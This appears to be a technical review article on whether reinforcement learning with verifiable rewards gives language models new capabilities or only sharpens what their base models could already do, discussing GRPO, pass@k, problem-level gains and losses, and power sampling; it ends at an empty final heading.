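# When reinforcement learning adds capabilities beyond a base model

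## What would it mean for reinforcement learning to add something new?

Developers usually train a large language model in at least two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an optimizer changes the model so that well-graded attempts become more likely. This has raised scores in mathematics and programming considerably, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, hold that current methods only make a model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally, since the base model matches the trained model's score when given enough attempts.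 Other researchers point to controlled experiments in which a model learns to combine skills that it had only used separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, compares the two bodies of evidence and argues that the question can't be answered until one states what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

### From next-token prediction to reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the token which actually comes next in the training text receives a high probability. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete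 response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(first token | x) × π(second token | x, first token) × … × π(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives every possible response a probability, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from it. The base model is the policy before the reinforcement learning under discussion, so what counts as new depends on which model that is. It often comes straight from pre-training, but the main comparison in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1.

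Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one, runs a test suite on submitted code, or checks a formal proof. Most of this work uses an outcome reward, a single number for the whole rollout, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. An outcome reward is easy to compute, but it doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through a mistaken argument gets the same reward as one with a sound argument.

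The aim of training is to maximize the average reward,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where E stands for the average over prompts x from the training set and rollouts y that the policy itself generates. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the policy's success rate. Policy-gradient methods raise it by following its slope with respect to the parameters:

∇J(θ) = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters most increases the log-probability of the rollout y. The factor in front sets the size and sign of the step. The baseline b is a reference level, such as the average reward. The update makes rollouts that score above b more likely and those that score below it less likely. Subtracting b does not change the average direction, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. A good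 baseline only makes the estimate less noisy. Since log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same weight, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to filler.

The average runs over the policy's own rollouts, so a correct solution that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the update, however highly the verifier would have scored it. Such a solution can still become more likely indirectly, because all responses share the same parameters and changing the probability of one changes the probability of others. Much of the dispute is about how far this indirect effect reaches.

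Three related methods differ in where the training text comes from. Rejection fine-tuning samples rollouts, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them as ordinary text. Distillation trains a model on the outputs or token probabilities of another, usually stronger, model. Mid-training continues next-token training on selected data between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### One training step in numbers

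Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the algorithm that most of the later experiments use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without it. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

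advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage then takes the place of r − b in the update. Suppose that G is 8 and that the verifier accepts 2 of the 8 rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so probability flows from the wrong rollouts to the correct ones. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

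| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

The full objective also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and often penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither affects the advantages.

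The top row matters most here. When all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put this in a general form. For right-or-wrong rewards the update from one prompt is exactly

g = σ (s₊ − s₋),

where σ is the group's standard deviation, s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the correct rollouts, and s₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. The quantity by which GRPO divides thus turns out to be the multiplier on the update. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous.

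If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous, meaning all correct or all incorrect, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time yields no signal in 66% of groups. This rises to 92% at a success rate of 1%, and to 99.2% at 0.1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, counting both all-correct and all-incorrect groups. One remedy is to discard such groups and sample others. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts this rule from DAPO, a GRPO variant, and writes it into the training objective as a constraint that each group must contain at least one correct and at least one incorrect rollout. The rule avoids wasting computation on empty updates, but the policy still learns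 nothing from a prompt it always fails.

A process reward can sometimes distinguish between failed rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a reward model scores every step, the trainer normalizes the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Eight failed rollouts whose steps differ in quality then receive different advantages. This adds a second source of error, because someone has to build a reward model that can tell good steps from bad ones.

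### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers sample it repeatedly. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem with success probability p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, however, and inserting the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the curve bends downward. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased alternative. One draws n rollouts, with n at least as large as k, counts the correct ones, c, and computes

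pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k rollouts that contain no correct one. Take again 8 rollouts with 2 correct, and let k be 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four rollouts and C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Inserting the observed rate of 0.25 into the simpler formula would have given 0.68. If a second problem had no correct rollouts at all, its estimate would be 0, and pass@4 over the two problems would be 0.39.

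The measure can change a great deal with k. On 164 hand-written programming problems, Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% with one rollout and 70.2% with a hundred. One of their problems had a success probability of 0.005 per rollout, so a hundred rollouts would include at least one success about 39% of the time.

Any pass@k comparison depends on how the models are sampled, particularly on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, since varied attempts help when only one needs to succeed. Lucky guesses can also distort the comparison. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a process that picked one at random would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues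 therefore manually checked the reasoning behind rare correct answers in part of their data. Results on code are easier to interpret because a program is far less likely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

The modern dispute began with such a comparison. *DeepSeekMath* tested one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks and reported that reinforcement learning improved its majority vote over several rollouts but did not change pass@k. The paper suggested that training had made correct responses more probable when they were already among the model's likelier candidates, without adding to its fundamental capabilities. Although this evidence was narrow, later work builds on both the measurement and the interpretation.

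### Why "impossible" needs a budget

A base model can produce any solution in the literal sense that it gives every possible response a positive probability. The softmax gives a token with logit z a probability proportional to e^z, which is greater than zero for every finite z, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its finitely many tokens. This is true even for correct proofs of unsolved conjectures, and even if the network's parameters are random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with astronomically many attempts, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct line of reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniform drawing produces one particular solution of 200 tokens with probability 10^−1000.

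In practice, some responses have probability zero because many evaluations truncate the distribution. Nucleus sampling with a setting of 0.95, for example, draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. But this truncation is part of the sampling procedure, so a researcher can change it without altering the model.

A usable definition therefore has to name a threshold. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible to a model if the probability s that a rollout passes the verifier exceeds a stated ε. Experiments record only whether n rollouts contain at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. A question with s well below 1/n will usually look unsolvable, but n failures don't establish that s is well below 1/n. After 8,192 failures in a row, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that s is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. This bound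 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so ruling out a success rate of one in a million would take about three million failures.

Qu ties the threshold to training and uses the term "effective support" for whether complete correct solutions turn up often enough to be found within a feasible budget of sampling and exploration. The budget that matters is the training run's, which can be larger or smaller than an evaluation's. At a success rate of one in 2,700, about one group of eight rollouts in 340 contains a success. A run that visits such a prompt ten times will probably produce no successes, but a run over thousands of similar prompts will produce several, and what the model learns from them may carry over to the rest.

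### Four senses of "new"

With a budget in hand, the claim that reinforcement learning adds something can mean at least four different things, each with its own test.

In the weakest sense, training makes a rare answer common. This is called sharpening, where the base model already produces correct responses within the budget and training raises their probability. Wu and colleagues analyze an idealized version in which training multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, lowers the probability of incorrect responses to compensate, and stays as close to the base model as the target reward allows. If correct responses start with a combined probability of 1% and end with 50%, each becomes 50 times as likely, so a method that accounted for one in a thousand correct answers before training still does afterwards. The sign of sharpening is a large gain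 in pass@1 with little change in pass@k at large k. In the idealized version, pass@k cannot fall at any k, so if it falls by more than sampling noise after actual training, the training has done something other than pure reweighting.

Training can also make a solution findable in a feasible number of attempts. Suppose that the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 rollouts and the trained model once in ten. For someone limited to a hundred attempts, the trained model has an ability that the base model lacks, although enough attempts would find the solution in both. The evidence would be a problem that the base model never solves in n rollouts and the trained model solves many times, with the same n, the same sampling settings and a check against lucky guesses. Sampling the base model far beyond n would then show how rare the solution was before training. The choice of n determines where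 sharpening ends and this sense of adding something new begins, which is one reason two laboratories can report opposite conclusions from similar curves.

A stronger claim is that training teaches a model to combine steps it can already perform into a new skill. A base model may perform every step of a solution reliably and still almost never produce the full solution, because it may fail to choose the right steps in the right order. Less reliable steps add to the difficulty. If twenty steps each succeed half the time, all twenty succeed in only about one in a million attempts. To test whether training combines steps, Qu proposes measuring each step separately by giving the model the intermediate state, naming the operation and checking the result. If the model performs each step reliably, does not produce the full solution within the budget before training, and does produce it afterwards,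 then training has taught it to combine the steps. Success on combinations that were not in the training data would strengthen the case, because a model can also memorize particular solutions.

Qu tried this on an artificial task. Operation F rotates a string of five digits one place to the left, operation G adds three to the first digit (modulo ten), and each problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first gave small models different supervised training, then identical GRPO, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. Qu tested the models on 150 held-out problems, with 64 rollouts per problem.

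| Model and prior training | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, F and G separately | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0.500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.180 → 0.482 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.893 → 1.000 |

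The bottom row is close to pure sharpening. The row for Gemma does not show composition out of nothing, because the training logs show that Gemma could already combine the skills on rare occasions. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 rollouts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 rollouts would contain about half a success on average, which is consistent with the model's zero successes in 9,600 rollouts on the held-out problems. The training run was large enough for such rare successes to occur. The Qwen model had the same separate skills and executed them almost perfectly, but it learned nothing.

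A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the part being tested. Models that had practised F alone and then seen 300 combined examples failed nearly every isolated test of G, yet used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring the parts predicts the outcome of training better than measuring effective support alone. The task is also far simpler than real mathematics.

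In the strongest sense, training would give the model a fact or a strategy that no training data contained. Reinforcement learning has done this outside language. Yue and colleagues cite programs for Go and Atari video games, which often began with no prior knowledge of play and discovered their own strategies. They note that language has vastly more possible moves, and that a language model starts from a pre-trained prior that steers what it tries. It is easy to design a clean test for a new fact. A researcher draws a random six-digit code after the training data is complete and rewards the model only for stating it. The base model has no reason to favour the right code among a million possibilities, so if the trained model states it reliably, the information came through the reward. It is harder to show that a strategy is new, because a text may contain it in other words or in another field.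 A researcher would need access to the full training data, a search of it that does not depend on wording, and a base model that fails to produce the strategy in a large, stated number of attempts.

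## Do reinforcement-trained models solve problems that their base models cannot?

The claim that a base model catches up with its reinforcement-trained version, given enough attempts, rests mainly on comparisons by Yue and colleagues. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pre-trained model. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, through MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, to AIME 2024. They also tested two coding models and one that reads diagrams, all trained by reinforcement learning from models that had already been instruction-tuned or distilled. Both models in each comparison received the same prompt, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings. The maximum number of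 attempts per problem, k, was typically 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

### Where the curves cross

The base model's pass@k curve started lower than the trained model's but rose more steeply, overtaking it somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. On AIME 2024, trained models with especially strong first attempts began nearly 30% ahead of their base models but still fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

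Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, and recorded both ends of the curve during training. The Omni-MATH test set has 821 problems, and all figures are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
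| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps the model had made most of its gains in pass@1 with almost no loss of coverage. Coverage fell by 0.8 points on Omni-MATH, or about seven problems, and on MATH500 the trained model solved five more problems than the base model. The other five algorithms in the study also finished slightly above the base model on MATH500. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Over the same steps, pass@1 on the 2,000 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, which means that much of the later improvement was specific to those problems. The decline at large k may therefore be partly due to long training on a small, single-subject set, and it might not occur in a run on broader data.

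Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model reasons in new ways by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.2 means that the model assigned the actual tokens a typical probability of 1/1.2, or 83%. The researchers sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one for each of two AIME problems, then computed each response's perplexity under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, and the researchers concluded that the base model was likely to generate such responses.

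This evidence is weaker than it looks, both because it rests on two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive step to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000. That step makes the solution 10,000 times rarer but raises its perplexity by less than 1%. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model predicts the trained model's writing well on average, but not that it would have taken the decisive step.

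A distilled model, by contrast, stayed well above its base model over the whole range of k. This model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. A model of this size evidently has room to improve at large k, so a performance ceiling alone doesn't explain the flat or falling curves after reinforcement learning. But a teacher supplies complete solutions that the student might never have sampled, whereas reinforcement learning in these experiments only judged the model's own attempts.

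### Problems gained and problems lost

A pass@k curve shows only totals, so it doesn't change if a model gains ten problems through training and loses ten others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models problem by problem. They counted a problem as gained if the trained model solved it at least once within the sampling budget and the starting model never did, and as lost in the opposite case. Most comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 rollouts per problem, but the OLMo-2 comparison used 256.

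| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

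Losses exceed gains in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. Two samples from the same model would differ on a few problems, because a problem with a success rate near one in n may be solved in one sample and not the other. These chance differences should split about evenly between gains and losses. Chance would practically never produce a split of 36 to 163, but it would produce one at least as uneven as Phi-4's about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as OLMo-2's about one time in seven.

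The starting models had also solved far more problems than they had missed, so training could lose more solutions than it could gain. Version 1 of ProRL solved 36 of the 841 problems that its starting model had missed (4.3%) and missed 163 of the 2,563 that the starting model had solved (6.4%). The loss rate is still higher than the gain rate, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw counts.

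To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general, Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on worked solutions. On the 272 problems of Minerva, DAPO had a higher pass@1 (40.8% against 36.0%). With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model gained 28 problems and lost 18 compared with the base model, while the DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, so training on these data does not necessarily reduce coverage.

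### Lucky answers

In all of these counts, a problem is considered solved if its final answer is correct. Uniform guessing on the AIME would reach 64% with 1,024 attempts per problem and 99.97% with 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% and ProRL 83.3%. The two scores differ by three problems out of thirty, and both are lower than guessing would achieve.

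The models don't guess uniformly, since most of their answers cluster on a few values. But a model that picked a random number in one rollout out of ten would make about 819 guesses in 8,192 attempts, and would guess the answer to 56% of the problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Reinforcement learning makes such lucky guesses rarer by reducing the variety of final answers. In 32 rollouts per question, the entropy of ProRL's answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while its average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Taking the exponential of the entropy converts this to a drop from about 3.7 equally frequent answers per question to 1.9. Part of a base model's lead at large k could therefore come from wrong reasoning that varies enough to produce the right number by chance.

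*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure, CoT-Pass@K, meant to exclude correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a rollout as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the reasoning written out before the answer, are correct. If 3 of 1,024 rollouts reach the right answer but only one does so by a valid argument, the score at K = 512 is 0.875 under pass@k and 0.5 under CoT-Pass@K.

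There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each one three times. The researchers reported results under three rules, accepting a solution if any, most or all of its judgments were favourable. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reinforcement-trained version. Ordinary pass@k showed the familiar crossing, in which the trained model leads at small K and the base model overtakes it at large K. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon finds valid solutions too, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

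The measure filters out correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In one example, an AIME problem asks about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square, put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

The judge is also the study's weak point. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it may reject base-model solutions that are sound but terse. It can also accept flawed solutions, and these errors matter more as K grows. If ten rollouts from the base model reach the right answer by luck, through flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed arguments, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Requiring three favourable judgments helps less than it might seem, because the judge can miss the same plausible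 mistake all three times. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand and found that at least one of the three rules classified each case correctly, but this doesn't establish that any single rule is reliable.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers can come from invalid reasoning. They read every correct-answer solution to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its rollouts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right when answering without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five of six problems, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. These checks show that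 many rare base-model successes rest on valid reasoning, but they cover few AIME problems and used smaller models than the CoT-Pass@K study. Coding results are stronger evidence against the objection, because lucky passes are rare in code and the two models' pass@k curves still cross. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems that Yue and colleagues list individually, the trained model solved one problem that the base model did not and failed four that the base model solved.

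Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding only final answers promotes valid reasoning. Let α be the probability that a valid argument ends in the right answer and β the same probability for an invalid one. If α exceeds β and the group is large, valid arguments receive a positive GRPO advantage on average and invalid ones a negative advantage. If 20% of arguments are valid, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average advantage is about +1.46 for valid arguments and −0.36 for invalid ones. But the policy has already sampled the valid arguments that receive a positive advantage, so the theorem is compatible with pure sharpening.

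### How a model can learn something and still score lower

Even with a perfect verifier, a model's score at large k can fall while it learns to solve new problems. Suppose that a test has 100 problems. Training raises the success rate on ten of them from one in a million rollouts to one in two, and lowers it on fifteen others from one in 200 to one in 100,000. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of the fifteen and almost none of the ten, while the trained model solves all of the ten and almost none of the fifteen. Pass@1024 therefore falls by about five points.

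A simplified policy with one logit for each method of solving a problem shows how training can cause such losses. The slope of the success rate with respect to a method's logit is the method's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the overall success rate. If two correct methods have probabilities of 9% and 1% and everything else fails, the overall success rate is 10%. The slope is 0.09 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.081 for the common method and 0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.009 for the rare one, which is one-ninth as large. This difference does no harm on this problem, since both methods work. But the rare method may be the only one that works on another problem, and shared parameters can carry the preference for the common method over to it.

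Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model falls behind at large k only because its output is less random. They raised its temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, which on AMC 2023 meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but remained below the base model. A higher temperature makes token choices more varied, but it doesn't necessarily restore a method that training has made a thousand times rarer. Wu and colleagues found that in ProRL, average uncertainty per token rose while the variety of final answers fell.

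A model can also lose new successes as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Compared with the starting model, it had gained 13 problems on OlympiadBench and lost 22 by step 30, but had gained only 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On AIME 2025, the number of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 21 to 22 partway through the run and ended at 20. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a smaller and more recent test, also found both a gain and a loss at one checkpoint. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, equivalent to one problem in a set of thirty.

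### Evidence that coverage can grow

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *ProRL*, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team observed new reasoning patterns after training. Liu's team suggested that earlier experiments had often stayed within a single domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped after too few updates for real exploration to begin. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To help the model keep exploring during a long run, it adds several techniques to GRPO, including a penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodic resets of that reference.

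*The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with the ProRL study, tested the ProRL model on puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. It concentrated on tasks that the ProRL study had highlighted as hard for the starting model. On nine tasks, ProRL needed far fewer attempts, but the starting model also solved every question when given the most attempts. In hard graph colouring, for example, ProRL solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the starting model overtook ProRL as the number of attempts increased. In leg_counting, ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

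On the remaining three tasks, arc_1d, boxnet and graph colouring with 20 vertices, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest budget tested. Training made problems solvable within a budget that had not been enough before. The starting model's success rate could have been one in a hundred thousand or one in a trillion, so the results can't distinguish the amplification of very rare successes from a new combination of skills. Of the 48 problems that version 2 of ProRL gained, 39 were non-mathematical. This fits the view, which Wu and colleagues attribute to other researchers, that sharpening dominates in subjects where the starting model already had thorough training. Wen and colleagues cite a further exception in code. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron reported significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting gap on LiveCodeBench.

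Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, examined whether the sharpening comes from the training before reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during the run. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with GRPO alone, with supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, or with that fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

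On GSM8K, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. In the conventional sequence, supervised fine-tuning came first and raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that direct reinforcement learning expands what the model can do, and that sharpening arises only after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the fine-tuned model having already seen solutions to the same questions, which leaves little to discover through reinforcement learning.

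The experiment's result depends on which model is treated as the base. The conventional sequence also raised pass@32 relative to the pre-trained checkpoint, although its last stage lowered pass@32 relative to the fine-tuned model. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct reinforcement learning roughly matched the conventional sequence at k = 1, 8 and 32. Fine-tuning alone on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, did better than direct reinforcement learning at k = 8 and k = 32.

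The case for expansion is less secure, because 32 attempts are too few to distinguish it from sharpening. If a success rate rises from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the base model would almost certainly solve the problem within a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also skipped supervised fine-tuning, and their pass@k curves still crossed those of the base models, often at a k larger than 32. Some of the measured gain may also come from learning the answer format, since Bansal and colleagues gave the base checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models none. Training from some early checkpoints failed with certain random seeds, and the headline results exclude those runs. Direct reinforcement learning was also less effective on the harder MATH problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy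 text to pre-training.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling the base model differently should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling complete responses in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the response and α is 4. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The procedure uses no answer key, verifier or training data.

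Sampling whole responses in proportion to p⁴ differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose that opening A leads to one response with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the openings have weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the model samples A only 16% of the time. Under p⁴, the weights are 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so it samples A 84% of the time. Sampling from p⁴ therefore favours openings that lead to at least one very probable response over those that lead to many less probable ones.

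Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. The program drafts a block of text, picks a random position in what it has written so far, and regenerates everything after it. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under p⁴ and how likely the program was to propose each one. After ten rounds it moves on to the next block. On MATH500 this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final response. The GRPO models were trained on MATH problems.

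| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sampling from p⁴ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

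For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the temperature alone recovers two thirds of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, and sampling from p⁴ recovers 87%. With several responses per problem, the p⁴ sampler did better than GRPO on MATH500, and its score converged with the base model's as the number of responses grew. Since the base model's parameters never changed, it must already have had the capabilities these scores required. The Phi results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO left that model worse at coding, which suggests a poor training run.

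*Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a faster sampler for the same distribution, which matched or outperformed the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Those benchmarks were again of moderate difficulty, and the method has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and reported 13.75% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.58% for standard sampling and 13.33% for always taking the most likely token. On the 90 problems from AIME 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.00%, the same as standard sampling. Across these AIME problems, it also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

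This contrast plausibly arises because sampling from p⁴ promotes responses to which the base model assigns high probability, while reinforcement learning promotes those that the verifier accepts. On moderately difficult problems, these are largely the same responses. When the base model's most probable response is wrong, more sharpening only makes the error more consistent, whereas a verifier can still pick out a rare correct attempt. Karan and Du's result therefore supports the sharpening account for benchmarks such as MATH500, but does not test it on problems that the base model seldom solves.

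### Why the strongest systems don't settle the question

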